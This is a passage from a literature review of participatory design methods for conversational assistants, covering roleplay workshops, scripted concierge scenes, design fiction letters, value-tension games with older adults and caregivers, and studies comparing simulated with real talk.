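Under the plan, the interviewers would ask builders how they expected to use the workshop's results and whether the framework suited their existing practices. They would ask outside stakeholders how well the process had brought out their values and whether the prototype embodied them. Interviews can explain what ratings can't, such as which remark changed a developer's mind. They may also help with the framework's incomplete handling of power between participants, a weakness the authors admit. If asked in private, a tenant might say that she had kept quiet in front of the benefits manager.

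However, detailed interviews don't compensate for an all-European sample. Families in different countries may disagree about whether a daughter should know what medicine her father takes, and a longer interview with a European father would not reveal that disagreement.

The website's quotations from people who used the toolkit are all favourable. A consultant describes having had "our value glasses on". A co-founder explains that the team could see which values it had considered and where, and then make changes. This is more informative because it describes something the team could do with its documents. One user is confident that the team has become more aware of users' values. That may be true, but the user can't observe the builders' awareness, so it would be better to check what they changed.

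The website also claims that professionals could use the results directly in their workflows. A developer who has just designed an imaginary assistant can sincerely say that the flowchart would be useful without ever having built anything from one. Asking again six months later would be a better test. None of the quotations mentions the roleplay or a fault it revealed.

### The part played by roleplaying

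Roleplaying is the last of the framework's three activities, and the control had none of them, so even a large and well-measured gain could be attributed only to the workshop as a whole. The roleplay certainly affected what respondents saw, because the plan was to turn its transcript into the script for the survey. But participants had already drafted much of the wording in their flowcharts before the roleplay, and Sadek and colleagues do not specify who would turn the transcript into a script or how freely that person could tidy the lines.

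To isolate the effect of the roleplay, researchers could have every group complete the first two activities and draft its conversations. Half of the groups would then act out their drafts, while the other half would read theirs silently and discuss them for the same length of time with the same discussion prompts. If the groups that acted found more faults, the acting would probably be the reason.

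A longer list of faults isn't necessarily better, since some might never affect a real user. To check the predictions, the researchers would also have to build the assistant, let people use it, and record which predicted faults occurred and which failures no group had predicted. The preprint's plan ends with the survey and includes none of these steps.

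## Teenagers and actors performing scripts about AI assistants

Acting was the main activity at IDEO's summer camp, whereas participants in the VSCA workshop act only after two other activities. Teenagers at the camp performed scripts about an AI concierge, talked about them and rewrote them. In other projects on future assistants, theatre experts helped build a performance, or researchers sent people letters from an imagined future. Comparing these projects gives some idea of what people notice when they act in a scene and when they only watch or read.

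### Campers playing an AI concierge

IDEO ran the session at d.camp, a week in which teenagers apply design methods to everyday problems. Campers worked in groups of four to six. Each scenario, such as planning a trip with friends, had two scripts, and the AI concierge might be extremely friendly in one and extremely professional in the other. IDEO admits that roleplay can be awkward for anyone past second grade, so the designers made the scripts look like something from a film and gave the camper playing the AI over-the-top sunglasses.

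After performing the scripts, the campers said what had felt fun or helpful and which moments had felt "icky". Then they wrote several versions of their own in under an hour. "Icky" works well in a discussion prompt because teenagers can use it before they know whether their objection is about privacy, flattery or something else. Someone still has to ask them why a moment felt icky, because designers need the reasons to know what to change.

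IDEO wanted to learn what a concierge should know about a group of friends and when it should step in, for instance if they disagree about a hotel. In an interview, a teenager can answer that it should help without taking sides. A script has to be more specific, because the camper in the sunglasses must either say a particular sentence to two annoyed friends or keep quiet. Rewriting the script is useful for the same reason, since it turns a complaint into a line the group can try out.

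In its own account, IDEO includes no outcome data or rewritten script and does not say which character the campers preferred. IDEO credits the acting with engaging the campers' emotions as well as their intellect. The acting may have done this, but the
props and permission to be silly may also have helped, and IDEO describes no group that discussed the scripts without performing them.

A trip with friends is also an easy subject. In *Designing Supportive Conversational Agents With and For Teens*, Lopatovska and Davis (2023) took on a harder one, agents that support teenagers, and sorted the causes of teenagers' sadness and stress into themes. Lopatovska, Turpin and colleagues had published the project's findings on conversation design a year earlier, in "Capturing Teens' Voice in Designing Supportive Agents". A camper can play someone annoyed about a hotel without revealing anything personal.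 If organisers ask her to play a sad teenager and don't give her a character, she may draw on her own life in front of people she will sit with at lunch. Organisers could avoid this by writing characters from a list of common causes of sadness and stress.

### What a second version of a script adds

A person who hears only one script for a product that doesn't exist has little to compare it with. Suppose four friends are choosing where to stay, and one of them, Maya, has told the concierge in a private message that she can spend £40 a night. In the friendly script, the concierge tells the group, "You're all going to love the beach house! And Maya, don't worry, I'll find you something closer to your £40." A camper who hears only this script may sincerely say it was fine, because the concierge was cheerful and found a house.

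Then the group performs the professional script: "The beach house has the best reviews. It is above Maya's limit of £40. Shall I remove it?" The camper can now tell that somebody chose the cheerfulness, and she may miss it or be relieved that it has gone. The designers can learn something about the cheerfulness from either reaction, because the friends, the house and the money have stayed the same. Having two scripts also lets a camper who dislikes one say that she prefers the other, which is more polite than criticising it to the adults who wrote it.

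Both concierges, however, have just told three people what Maya can afford. A group discussing which one sounded better could easily miss this, because comparing two versions draws attention to their differences. The housing-benefit group likewise overlooked what both of its drafts lacked until it was given a discussion prompt about harm. Groups that compare scripts therefore need a prompt such as "What did both versions do?"

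A contrast can mislead in other ways too. If the friendly concierge also talks more and interrupts more, organisers can't tell which trait the campers disliked. Most people who hear a gushing concierge and then a stiff one will probably ask for something in between. That still leaves the designers a wide range to choose from, so a third script from inside that range would help. The campers may also prefer whichever version they performed second, or whichever had the funnier actor. Organisers can reduce these effects by having half of the groups start with the other script and by having the same camper wear the sunglasses in both.

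In the VSCA workshop, builders and outside stakeholders draft separately, so nobody controls how the two versions differ. This makes it harder to tell what caused a reaction, but it can produce a difference the organisers hadn't thought of. IDEO's campers could compare only the characters the designers had chosen, at least until they began to rewrite.

Researchers can also let people try the contrasting designs in person. Reig, Luria and colleagues (2020) used user enactments, in which participants take part in a future situation staged by researchers. Participants interacted with a service robot that housed a single agent, agents that moved between different robots and devices, and several agents that shared one robot. Most people would struggle to say in a questionnaire how many agents they want in a robot, but trying more than one arrangement at least gives them an experience to refer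 to.

### Theatre experts devising a performance

Contrasts also came up in a project with professional performers. *Robotic Futures* (Luria, Choi and colleagues, 2020) started from the problem that devices such as the Amazon Echo answer one speaker at a time but sit in rooms that several people share. Designers know little about how such an agent should respond to the social activity around it. To explore this, designers and theatre experts devised an immersive performance, which brings the audience into the world of the piece. They made it by trying things out together instead of starting from a finished play.

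The researchers looked at which interactions with the agents lasted through this process and which did not, and derived their design considerations from both. Their lessons therefore came from making the performance rather than from what an audience said afterwards. They focused on how an agent that belongs to one person differs from one that a household shares, and on what each might do in the home.

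Ownership is a good subject for actors, as an invented scene shows. A father asks an AI assistant when his daughter came home last night. The assistant might reasonably tell him if the whole family shares it, but arguably shouldn't if it belongs to her. In that case, the person playing the assistant has to find a reply while the father and daughter watch. "I can't tell you that" sounds loyal, but the father will conclude that his daughter was late. People acting the scene would probably discover this problem on the first attempt, whereas a written rule that the assistant must keep its owner's secrets would not reveal it.

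Designers should pay attention when an interaction keeps failing in rehearsal. If experienced performers can't find a reason for a person to go on talking to the agent, real people may stop talking to it as well. Interactions that survive rehearsal are harder to interpret, because performers also keep what is entertaining. A quarrel about whose side an assistant is on makes a better scene than a correct reminder to put the bins out, although a household might value the reminder more. Theatre experts are good judges of timing and silence, but they don't necessarily know what it is like to be 15 and unable to afford the beach house, so they can't replace the campers.

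### Letters from imagined futures

In *Letters from the Future*, Luria and Candy (2022) had people read letters rather than act in or watch a performance. The letters are a kind of design fiction, a story or object from an imagined future that designers use to start a discussion. Luria and Candy interviewed a robotics researcher, a designer and an artist about the futures they wanted, feared and expected, and turned each interview into a letter. They then posted the letters, one at a time and in random order, to 15 people who study robots or other social agents. After each letter, the participants answered 13 questions online.

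In one letter, from 2031, a middle school principal complained that the reader's child had tried to cheat the algorithm of an automated tutor called Tutori, and enclosed the tutor's report on the child. In another, dated 2034, a company reviewed how well the reader had lived up to their own values that year, as judged by a "values agent". The last, from 2039, came from an underground organisation offering an agent that would guard the home against surveillance as a dog guards it against burglars. One participant said at least two of the letters had "completely fooled" the reader for several minutes.

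A letter can cover parts of a future that a conversation leaves out. A roleplay about Tutori would probably be a child and a tutor talking about fractions, whereas the principal's letter brought up what a school does with the tutor's reports. One participant wrote that researchers also need to think about periods without interaction. Luria and Candy give data storage as an example. People roleplaying a conversation can easily overlook these periods because nobody speaks during them.

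Readers found it harder to imagine themselves as customers of the values agent, and one was "a little confused about why I had signed up". They accepted the school's letter more readily, even if they had no children, and one felt proud of the child for manipulating the system. Luria and Candy conclude that a story about someone close to the reader seems to be the most engaging. The evidence for this is weak, because the school's letter was also dated closest to the present, and participants found the underground organisation's future too unrealistic. Still, organisers of a roleplay could easily try the idea by asking a camper to play her younger brother using the concierge instead of playing herself.

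The letters were harder to compare than IDEO's scripts because they differed in subject, date and main character, which made them three separate futures rather than three versions of one situation. Participants also answered questions about each letter separately and never discussed the letters with one another. Luria and Candy call the lack of comparison a missed opportunity, and suspect that it and the survey format partly explain why the results contained little that was new or surprising. They suggest that a later project could design several agents for education alone and discuss them in a live group. The results may also have been unsurprising because the readers were specialists who already knew the usual arguments about data and regulation. Parents of schoolchildren might have given more surprising answers to the letter about Tutori.

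### Reviewing a performance on video

Luria and Candy used a survey, so they could not ask people what they meant by their answers. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) went much further with follow-up questions in *Beyond Driving*, a study of what people would do in a self-driving car. Nine participants kept a diary of their journeys for a week. Each then wrote three scripts about future journeys, describing what happened before and after the ride but leaving the ride itself open. They each chose two to act out in a mock-up of a car's cabin, with city streets or highways projected around it. When participants wanted a device that the cabin lacked, they wrote its name on a blank card and put the card where the device should go.

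Immediately after each of the 18 enactments, a researcher and the participant watched parts of the video together. The researcher asked what the participant had been doing and feeling, and why each card was where it was. One participant, a 26-year-old PhD student, had apparently done nothing during her ride. She explained that motion sickness had always restricted what she could do in vehicles. Without that explanation, an observer might have thought she was relaxed. The researchers then asked what services might help, and together they came up with white noise, adjustable massage seats, sunshades and voice prompts about the journey. Another participant had stared out of the window for a long time. He connected this with the late hour in his scenario and his wish to keep his mind from going blank.

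Video could be just as useful for conversation roleplaying, where a hesitation may matter more than the words after it. Half an hour after Dana's "I suppose so" in the housing-benefit example, the developer may remember only that she agreed, and the tenant playing her may not remember hesitating at all. An organiser can stop the recording just before she speaks and ask the tenant what she was thinking. The organiser can also question the person playing the assistant, who may have softened a line without noticing. Nobody played the assistant in the car, so Chen and colleagues could ask about only one side of the interaction.

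People don't always explain their own behaviour correctly, however. Participants in the mock-up complained of its smell and its uncomfortable seats, and some of them yawned. If a researcher stops the video at a yawn and asks what it meant, the participant may feel obliged to give a more interesting explanation than the stuffy room. Asking "What was happening here?" is safer, provided the researcher will accept "nothing" as an answer. Every interview included the video, so Chen and colleagues can't say how much it added.

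Interviewing campers also takes time. If an organiser spent 20 minutes reviewing each of two scripts with each of five campers, the interviews would take 200 minutes, several times as long as the campers spent writing their new versions. Watching three short clips as a group would be quicker, but a teenager who was shy about wearing the sunglasses may also be uncomfortable watching herself in them.

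In Chen and colleagues' study, the car stayed the same while the journey changed. On a trip to a bakery, the PhD student mostly looked for nearby bakeries and kept in touch with friends. On her morning commute to the lab, she answered messages so that she could study without interruption later. IDEO's scripts varied the assistant and kept the occasion the same. A team could vary both by having campers perform scripts in which the friendly concierge and the professional one each plan a holiday and then a trip to a funeral. If the campers liked the friendly one only for the holiday, the designers would know not to give the concierge a single manner.

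### Acting compared with watching

Acting out a script seems to help most when the problem is in the wording or timing of a reply. A reader can let a slightly insulting line pass, but the camper it insults has to answer it, and the group sees her struggle. Performers also react in ways they hadn't planned, and an organiser can ask about those reactions afterwards. In the car, for example, some participants became visibly wary of the cameras, which is a more specific clue about privacy than a high privacy rating on a questionnaire.

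People watching a scene can notice more of it than the people performing. The refrigeration technician who saw the danger in the "crystal globe" was watching, while the designers performing with it had their own parts to think about. Reading a letter leaves even more time to think, which may be why Luria and Candy's participants wrote about regulation and stored data. It would be sensible for some members of a group to watch while others act, and then to swap, though this judgement is based on only a handful of cases.

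The cases can't settle the matter because they differ in too many ways. IDEO's campers were teenagers planning a trip, while the readers of the letters were researchers thinking about schools and surveillance. If the campers talked more about feelings, their age or the subject could be the reason. A fairer comparison would have actors and watchers judge the same performance. In each group of five, organisers could draw lots to choose two people to act while the other three watch. They could plant faults in the script, such as the disclosure of Maya's budget or a wrong price, and have everyone privately write down what they would change before any discussion. If the actors found more of the faults in tone and the watchers found more of the disclosures, that would support dividing the work between them. The test wouldn't show who notices faults that the organisers hadn't thought to plant.

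Some designers would consider such a test irrelevant. *Fake It to Make It* (2021), an opinion piece on early robot prototypes, argues that exploratory design research should value possibility over replicability. This is reasonable for the lines that campers write. If a teenager thinks of a better way for the concierge to mention money, the line is useful whether or not anyone at another camp would have thought of it. But the argument does not cover claims about people in general, such as that Gen Z dislikes friendly assistants or that acting brings out feelings that interviews miss. A company that builds a product on these claims needs to know whether they hold for people who were not at the camp.

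First reactions may also not last. One participant in the car expected its novelty to wear off, after which he would want other things to do on the way. The campers heard each concierge in one short scene, and a character that is fun at camp could be tiresome by the third trip. IDEO does not report asking them again after the summer.

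## Groups working through value conflicts in voice assistants

In the VSCA workshop, a group uses value dams and flows to discuss what to do when a feature that helps one person harms another. IDEO's campers could say which concierge they preferred, but they didn't have to resolve such conflicts. In *A Workshop-Based Method for Navigating Value Tensions in Collectively Speculated Worlds*, Haghighi, Jörke and colleagues (2023) made value dams and flows part of a structured activity that borrows from games. They developed it over seven workshops with 113 people, for groups whose members have different kinds and amounts of expertise. The method, called collective speculation, focuses on technology in the background of everyday life, such as smart speakers. Players take one good effect and one bad effect of the same technology, then design a change that keeps the good effect and addresses the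 bad one.

### Four rounds of play

The original workshop lasts six hours and combines techniques from value-sensitive design, such as cards that bring out values, with game design and roleplay. Estrada and colleagues adapted it for older adults, and *They Make Us Old Before We're Old* (2024) describes how they ran each round.

The warm-up is about a deliberately provocative product called Toilet Buddy, an intelligent toilet that monitors people's nutrition and stress and chats with anyone who needs to vent. Players use craft materials to modify the toilet to address their concerns or increase its benefits. The organisers add constraints, such as "you have to use magic" or a ban on any technology less than 100 years old. This can put a mixed group on a more equal footing, because engineers have less of an advantage under these constraints.

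In the anticipation round, each team thinks of places where people might use the main technology, and another team votes on which place to explore. The teams also swap use cases and vote on them. They then list good and bad implications using the Tarot Cards of Tech, a deck from the Artefact Group that replaces discussion prompts here.

The third round introduces implication design, which Haghighi and colleagues define as "embedding a technology's ethical implications in its design". Players choose a bad implication and make an object that reveals it or protects people from it. For example, a player worried about a speaker that reports to a doctor could add a paper flag that goes up whenever it sends a message. A visitor can see the flag and ask who is getting the message, even if they have never read a privacy policy.

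Players roleplay in the last round, called the action round. One player becomes the moderator, relates the team's scenario to their own life, and draws one card with a good implication and one with a bad implication. The team places each stakeholder beside the card that person would care about more. If the cards read "the doctor notices an illness early" and "the family learns something private", the doctor probably goes beside the first, but players may disagree about the patient, who has reason to care about both. Everyone then builds a change that addresses both cards, and another player takes over as moderator.

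These rules can reduce a facilitator's work. Players take turns as moderator, the topic comes from the cards, and voting by another team makes it harder for a senior person to push a favourite idea. Teams can also run the workshop without its inventors, using the facilitation guide, slides and action card template on the project page, Stanford HCI's *collective speculation*.

### Thirteen older adults in the Tenderloin

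So and colleagues wanted to know what older adults would expect from a voice assistant for health at home, partly because their research group was building such assistants. They worked with a senior center in the Tenderloin, a San Francisco neighbourhood with high rates of poverty, crime and drug use and a long history of LGBTQ+ advocacy. The center's staff recruited 13 people with an average age of 70, many of whom had taken its technology classes. Everyone who disclosed their income reported less than $50,000 a year, and five people said they had a disability.

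The researchers spent four months adapting the workshop with the center, which thought six hours was too long for one sitting. They held four 90-minute sessions in one week instead, with Wednesday off. They enlarged the print, simplified the language, and gave a blind artist his own assistant for making prototypes. Ten people came to all four sessions, helped by a familiar room and extra pay for full attendance.

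To run the game in the Tenderloin, So and colleagues used six facilitators, almost one for every two participants, and they acknowledge that the facilitators had to step in much more than in the original method. One facilitator misunderstood a participant's idea for a welfare check, and the researchers corrected this only when they went through the recordings. Without the recordings, the facilitator's version might have gone into the notes.

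Participants rated the workshop 9.56 out of 10 on average and reported growing more confident in identifying ethical implications. They clearly enjoyed it, but people they knew had invited them, and no comparison group discussed the same assistant in a simpler format. The ratings also don't measure whether participants identified the implications that would matter in use.

### What the participants built

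Three of the four sessions were about an imagined device that could talk just as a human does. The user's doctor would program it to ask about health and pass on what it learned, and it would also serve as a companion. Participants made 45 prototypes for this scenario, after making 12 for Toilet Buddy.

Several participants dealt with the conflict between keeping people safe and leaving them alone. One man had asked the authorities to do a welfare check on an isolated friend, to find out whether he was alive in his room, but the friend refused the help. The man imagined the assistant making the check digitally, so that his friend wouldn't have to deal with anyone. Another man built an earpiece because he wanted to be able to disappear. "If you turn it on, they don't know where you are," he said. The blind artist made glasses that would hide the wearer's location and body temperature.

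Each design is reasonable alone, but if the friend puts on the earpiece, the welfare check can't tell whether he wants privacy or has collapsed. The two men were on different teams, and So and colleagues don't report anyone testing one design against the other. As a compromise, the earpiece could send a single message that its owner switched it on deliberately that morning, but this wouldn't help if he fell in the afternoon.

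A third man objected to Toilet Buddy because he feared that such technology would make him dependent, and that his family would rely on it to look after him instead of doing so themselves. An assistant could have this effect even if it respected every privacy setting, because a daughter who gets a reassuring message each morning has less reason to visit.

The conflict over medical information ended closer to agreement. A woman with several serious illnesses wanted the assistant to keep all her doctors informed, because miscommunication had once led her to believe she was on a heart transplant list. Two of her teammates worried about sensitive health data reaching employers and insurance companies. One of the two built a set of buttons that would send medical information to doctors and financial information to bankers. When the first woman suggested using her voice to reach her therapist during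 an episode of illness, the teammate who had built the buttons said she would be okay with that, even though she was "so negative when it comes to AI".

The buttons let people share information selectively, which is more useful to a developer than a general demand for privacy. But they control only who gets the information first. If the doctor's office sends it on to an insurer, the harm the button's maker feared still happens, even though the button worked as designed. A man on another team came closer to addressing this problem when he asked to know who received his data, what they did with it, and how his care changed as a result.

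In their appendix, So and colleagues credit each prototype to one person. They report that some participants built on others' ideas, but don't describe teams agreeing on a final design. Their account is therefore stronger evidence that the workshop brings out conflicts than that groups resolve them.

### Designing for people who are absent

The team that discussed the buttons also talked about caregivers who steal. One man described caregivers taking medicine meant for patients in severe pain. The woman with several doctors then designed a doorway camera that would count a caregiver's money when the caregiver arrived and left. If the amounts differed, it would lock the door and announce, "improper amount of money, please go back".

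No caregiver was there to respond as an employee under suspicion. A caregiver might, for example, arrive with $10 and leave with $50 because her client gave her $40 for tomorrow's groceries. If one player had read out the announcement and another had played the caregiver standing at the door with the shopping list, the team would probably have noticed the problem at once. Someone might also have asked what happens if there is a fire. In the account by So and colleagues, participants argued on behalf of stakeholders and built things for them, but did not act out conversations with the assistant, which the camera example shows would be worth adding.

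In *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) used the method with caregivers themselves. The paper cites these anti-theft designs as an example of how technology for older adults can put caregivers at risk. In two workshops, 18 home aides and six nursing assistants from care facilities discussed an imagined system of home sensors with a voice assistant and an app for caregivers. The caregivers thought being monitored might help them by documenting difficult working conditions, but they feared that others would misinterpret the data. The home aides were particularly worried about losing hours or their jobs and expected to have to learn the system and help their clients use it.

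Green and colleagues recommend letting caregivers control how others interpret information about their work. For the camera, this might mean letting the caregiver record the $40 before she reaches the door. However, the caregivers judged a different system from the one the older adults imagined, and the two groups never met. A workshop with both groups might produce a better design for the door, or the caregivers might say less in front of people who could be their clients.

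Participants in the Tenderloin were also more willing to give up other people's privacy than their own. One person proposed an implant for people living on the street, because they might lose a device, and another proposed a video feed of their tents. So and colleagues acknowledge this pattern and leave open how participants can design well for people who are absent.

Speaking about others did protect the participants. Six of the 13 identified as LGBTQ+ on a survey, but none spoke about their own experience in the workshop. Several did design for LGBTQ+ older adults, and one prototype would automatically identify other people's sexual orientation so that nobody would have to ask. It has potential for more inclusive social interaction, according to So and colleagues. That seems too generous, because the device would take away people's choice to keep their orientation to themselves, which those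 six participants had just made. A facilitator could have asked, without singling out anyone present, who might not want to be identified.

### How the fictional frame affects criticism

When the researchers introduced Toilet Buddy, many participants gasped or laughed. One called it "big brother", and another built a sledgehammer to smash it. The researchers had presented the toilet as hypothetical, without saying that similar technology already existed, to allow gut reactions. Rejecting an imaginary toilet is also easier than telling researchers that you dislike the kind of assistant they are building. So and colleagues believe that people had to be free to reject the technology before they could discuss its trade-offs in depth.

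The sledgehammer is weak evidence that fiction makes people more honest, though, because the warm-up encourages outrageous ideas. At one point, the organisers asked for a change that would get participants thrown out of the senior center. Participants also criticised real institutions freely. One woman said the fire department didn't know "diddly squat" about older adults' needs, and others complained about a government home-care programme. They might have been equally blunt about a real voice assistant, especially in a familiar place.

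Fiction can even discourage criticism when the participants write it themselves. In *I Beg to Differ*, Cheon, Sher and colleagues (2019) ran five workshops in which 25 students wrote stories about their future lives with a robot shared by a whole community. The students modelled part of each story in Play-Doh, then worked in twos and threes on a joint version. The researchers had brought together students from design, engineering and robotics, hoping for lively debate, but saw only a few open disagreements. They suspect that people were reluctant to criticise somebody else's imagination. Toilet Buddy avoids this problem because none of the players invented it.

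The students compromised easily over a robot's appearance. When one wanted wheels and his partner pointed out that the robot would have to climb stairs, they gave it a wheeled body and several small helpers with legs. But they avoided discussing their disagreements about values. When one student suggested that people could vent their frustration by beating robots, another replied that "a punching bag" was for that, and the group dropped the subject and finished its model. Cheon and colleagues found that such disagreements had no effect on the final designs. In collective speculation, the action round makes this kind of avoidance harder because the bad implication is on a card in front of the players.

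The students' stories also show how fiction can distract from the product. Cheon and colleagues asked for short stories set in the near future, but one student wrote about a private investigator hunting rogue robots in the year 252525. Another admitted that when she imagined a flying robot, she didn't have to think about how it would fly. Yet many of the concerns were ordinary and current, such as loneliness, families with nothing to talk about, and how often a robot needs charging. Having to build something also made the students more specific. The researchers recommend comparing such workshops with ones that use no fiction, but neither they nor So and colleagues made that comparison.

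In the Tenderloin, the scenario hid some ordinary faults. Its device could talk just as a human does, so it presumably never misheard a name or interrupted someone searching for a word, even though one participant with dementia said she sometimes couldn't remember words. Participants did think of some everyday problems, and two of them designed signals to tell the user that the system had crashed. But on the last day, nine of the 11 people present named privacy as the most important ethical issue. Privacy may really have mattered most to them, or the toilet on the first day may have focused their attention on privacy for the rest of the week.

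Testing a working system can reveal faults that do not show up in a scenario. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) describes a voice-based memory companion that researchers designed using storyboards and participatory activities with older adults. When they evaluated the working system, they found requirements that discussion alone had not revealed.

Speaking the assistant's lines is an easier way to look for such faults. During the Toilet Buddy discussion, the woman who later designed the doorway camera said it would help if a device checked whether she had changed her underwear. She acted out an exchange with Alexa, speaking both parts. Alexa asks whether she has changed today, she says yes, and Alexa replies, "Oh, no, you didn't." She meant this as support without shame. A man at the same workshop, who had said of Toilet Buddy, "I don't want it to nag," might have heard the reply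 as nagging.

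## Whether acted conversation resembles real use

The main objection to conversation roleplaying is that a person playing an assistant may not respond as the real one would, and people who are acting may not talk as they would if something depended on it. The woman at the senior center who spoke both parts of an exchange with Alexa knew what Alexa would say because she was making it up, and she had nothing to lose if the conversation went badly. The evidence on acting is fairly good, although it comes from police training and customer service rather than design workshops.

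### Police interviews and calls to the vet

British police must by law record their interviews with suspects. They have also recorded training interviews, in which officers question actors. Stokoe (2013), in *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk*, compared the two using conversation analysis, which examines talk down to its pauses and half-finished words. She concentrated on how the interviews open, which is easy to compare because official guidelines, which officers have to turn into speech, set out what they must do, such as identifying everyone present.

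Officers did broadly the same things in training as in real interviews. In training, however, they did them in a more elaborate or exaggerated way, so that an assessor could see each step, and they did some things that did not occur in the real interviews. Actors also responded differently from real suspects to officers' questions, which the officers had often worded differently, according to a later analysis of the same recordings reported in *Can humans simulate talking like other humans?* (Stokoe, Sikveland and colleagues, 2020).

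A trainee officer has a reason to make every step visible, since someone is assessing the performance. Players in a design workshop aren't assessed, but they act in front of people who will discuss what they said. In the housing-benefit example, everyone at the table was listening for signs of respect when the adviser promised not to look at any records without permission. A player improvising for such an audience may portray an assistant that keeps announcing how considerate it is, and the group may then record that users like this.

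The 2020 study looked at mystery shoppers, who pose as customers so that a company can check its service. The employee who answers doesn't know the call is a test. Stokoe and colleagues compared 48 of these calls to veterinary practices in the UK and Ireland with 63 calls from real pet owners. Most owners wanted an appointment. The shoppers asked almost exclusively what something cost or how it worked, although nobody had scripted this. Seventeen owners (27%) but no shoppers gave their pet's name without being asked. When a receptionist asked one shopper how much the dog weighed, the shopper said "oh I've no idea".

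Two of the calls were about putting an animal to sleep. The owner's voice wobbled as they broke off before the word "sleep" and asked to be there when it happened. The shopper hesitated a little, then finished the phrase and asked for the price. The researchers had too few calls of this kind to compare them thoroughly, but it is hard to imagine someone without a rabbit speaking as the owner did.

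Some of the differences come from what the shoppers chose to ask rather than how well they acted. A person who only wants a price has little reason to mention that the dog is called Brownie. Some of the samples are also small. Fifteen of 19 shoppers stumbled over questions about breed or weight, but receptionists asked only two real owners such questions, so it means little that both answered fluently.

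Still, a simulation also fails if people ask the wrong questions, and this can happen in roleplaying. One owner rang to cancel an appointment because her doctor could only see her at that time about an infected insect bite she got while walking the dog. No shopper presented a receptionist with anything like this. A workshop won't show how an assistant handles a cancellation unless a player thinks of cancelling.

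Organisers can reduce the problem by giving players the facts a real user would know. Dana's card could include her exact rent, her landlord's name and the date she moved. Casting someone who has been in the situation is even better. The tenant who played Dana had claimed housing benefit the year before. A developer in the same role would be more likely to lack the details, like the shopper who couldn't say what the dog weighed.

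People who train health professionals have the same problem. Atkins (2018), in *Assessing health professionals' communication through role-play*, compared simulated consultations in British general practice with real ones, and Stokoe and colleagues describe the differences she reported as similar and consequential. Stokoe (2014), in *The Conversation Analytic Role-play Method (CARM)*, has trainees discuss recordings of real encounters in slow motion instead of taking part in simulations. Pilnick, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Conversation Analysis Based Simulation (CABS)*, keep the actors, because health professionals value the chance to think and react in real time, but base the simulation on patterns observed in real talk. *What Counts as 'Real' in Healthcare Interaction?*, a study of people speaking through an avatar, recommends training simulated patients in what people really do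 in a given setting instead of relying on what they imagine someone might say, although this can be slow and expensive.

The council could follow this advice with less effort by listening to a few dozen recorded calls to its benefits office before anyone writes Dana's scenario. The recordings would show which facts claimants volunteer and what they call back about, but not how they talk to software, because the callers were speaking to a clerk.

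### How people talk to software

*Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants* (Völkel, Buschek and colleagues, 2021) reports from earlier research that people tend to regard a machine as a limited listener and adapt to it. They speak more formally and precisely, hesitate less and rely more on commands and keywords. They also copy the machine's vocabulary and sentence structure, and researchers think they do this to make sure it understands. One of the reviewed studies found that the median command to a voice assistant was four words long.

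In a roleplay, the person playing the user can see that she is talking to a developer, who will understand almost anything she says, so it is natural for her to say "That was before they cut my shifts." On the council's website, Dana might instead type "wages wrong", or accept the figure because correcting it looks like too much trouble. The developers need to know which she would do, because an assistant that handles the full sentence perfectly doesn't help her if she never writes it.

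The research in this review is from 2021 or earlier and mostly concerns voice assistants that handled little beyond short requests. People who now chat with a language model every day may have stopped speaking to assistants in keywords. Acting can't settle this, so a team has to watch people use the product or something they believe is the product.

### Keeping the wizard within limits

A Wizard of Oz study provides the second option, since the user doesn't see the person replying. But the hidden person (the "wizard") still understands jokes, notices distress and knows what the project is for. Sarkar, Drosos and colleagues argue in *Participatory prompting* (2023) that such a study directly informs a design only if the wizard's behaviour matches what the eventual system can do. They add that participants bring inflated ideas of AI from the media, academia and industry, and use them to fill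 the gaps in an incomplete prototype. A wizard who improvises too freely makes this worse.

*Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of rules for a wizard. "Metacognitive" here means helping people reflect on their own thinking. Twenty trained mechanical engineers, all new to generative AI, designed a bracket to hold an engine. They used software that generates parts after the user specifies the loads, the materials and the spaces that must stay empty. In an earlier study by the team, designers new to this software had often failed to produce a workable part. In the new study, some engineers had help from a voice agent that a person operated remotely, either secretly or openly, within limits that differed from agent to agent. A control group had no help.

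The first agent, SocratAIs, could only ask questions, so the wizard had to answer an engineer's question with another, such as why the software might have generated a certain shape. The second, HephAIstus, encouraged engineers to plan and sketch. Its wizard could answer factual questions, suggest strategies, share links and mark things on the screen. One of the researchers played both agents. In a third version, experts from the software company Autodesk gave whatever support they thought best. In all three versions, the wizard decided when to speak.

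Engineers with an agent produced more workable designs than those without. The rules also let Gmeiner and colleagues see differences between kinds of help. For example, questions alone had less effect once an engineer had settled on a wrong assumption. The researchers could not have learned this if the wizard playing SocratAIs had hinted at the answer.

However, the rules left the wizard to judge when to speak. An experienced person listening to an engineer think aloud can tell whether a silence means the engineer is working something out or is stuck, while software might interrupt in both cases. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the wizard's sense of timing, which a team would still have to build into the software.

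The council could write similar rules for its own wizard, who would see only what the claimant types, take facts only from the council's published guidance, and say so when the guidance has no answer. This would show whether claimants type "wages wrong" or a whole sentence. But a person can easily admit to not having an answer, and nobody would know yet whether a language model would do the same. The developers should test the model before they write the rules, so that the wizard doesn't portray an assistant they can't supply.

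### Dialogues with a perfect assistant

Völkel and colleagues asked 205 people, each working alone, to write both sides of conversations with a perfect voice assistant, assuming it had no technical limitations. The participants were native speakers of British English with an average age of 36, recruited online, and 94% had used a voice assistant at least once. Each received eight everyday situations, such as playing loud music when the neighbours are sensitive to noise, and then chose a ninth. For every line, they selected the speaker from a menu and typed what that speaker said.

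This produced 1,835 dialogues, averaging 44 words and five lines each. Two researchers independently coded 27 dialogues from each situation for the kinds of behaviour they contained. Four researchers then turned the results into a codebook. The first two recoded their sample with it, and the first author coded the rest, discussing doubtful cases with a colleague.

Most participants wanted an assistant that did more than carry out commands. In at least one dialogue, 88% had the assistant make a suggestion and 83% had it think ahead, for instance by offering to book cinema tickets when the user had asked only for the times. Some 59% gave it knowledge about the user, such as their habits or health. Fewer, 39%, had it express an opinion, and more than half never had it make a joke or a funny remark. About a fifth of the dialogues were plain requests that existing assistants could handle.

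These percentages count anyone who included a behaviour at least once in up to nine dialogues, so they overstate how often people wanted it. For example, 59% of participants gave the assistant knowledge about the user, but this knowledge appeared in only 28% of the dialogues about music, the situation where it was most common. A designer who read only the 59% figure might build an assistant that brings up personal details in every conversation.

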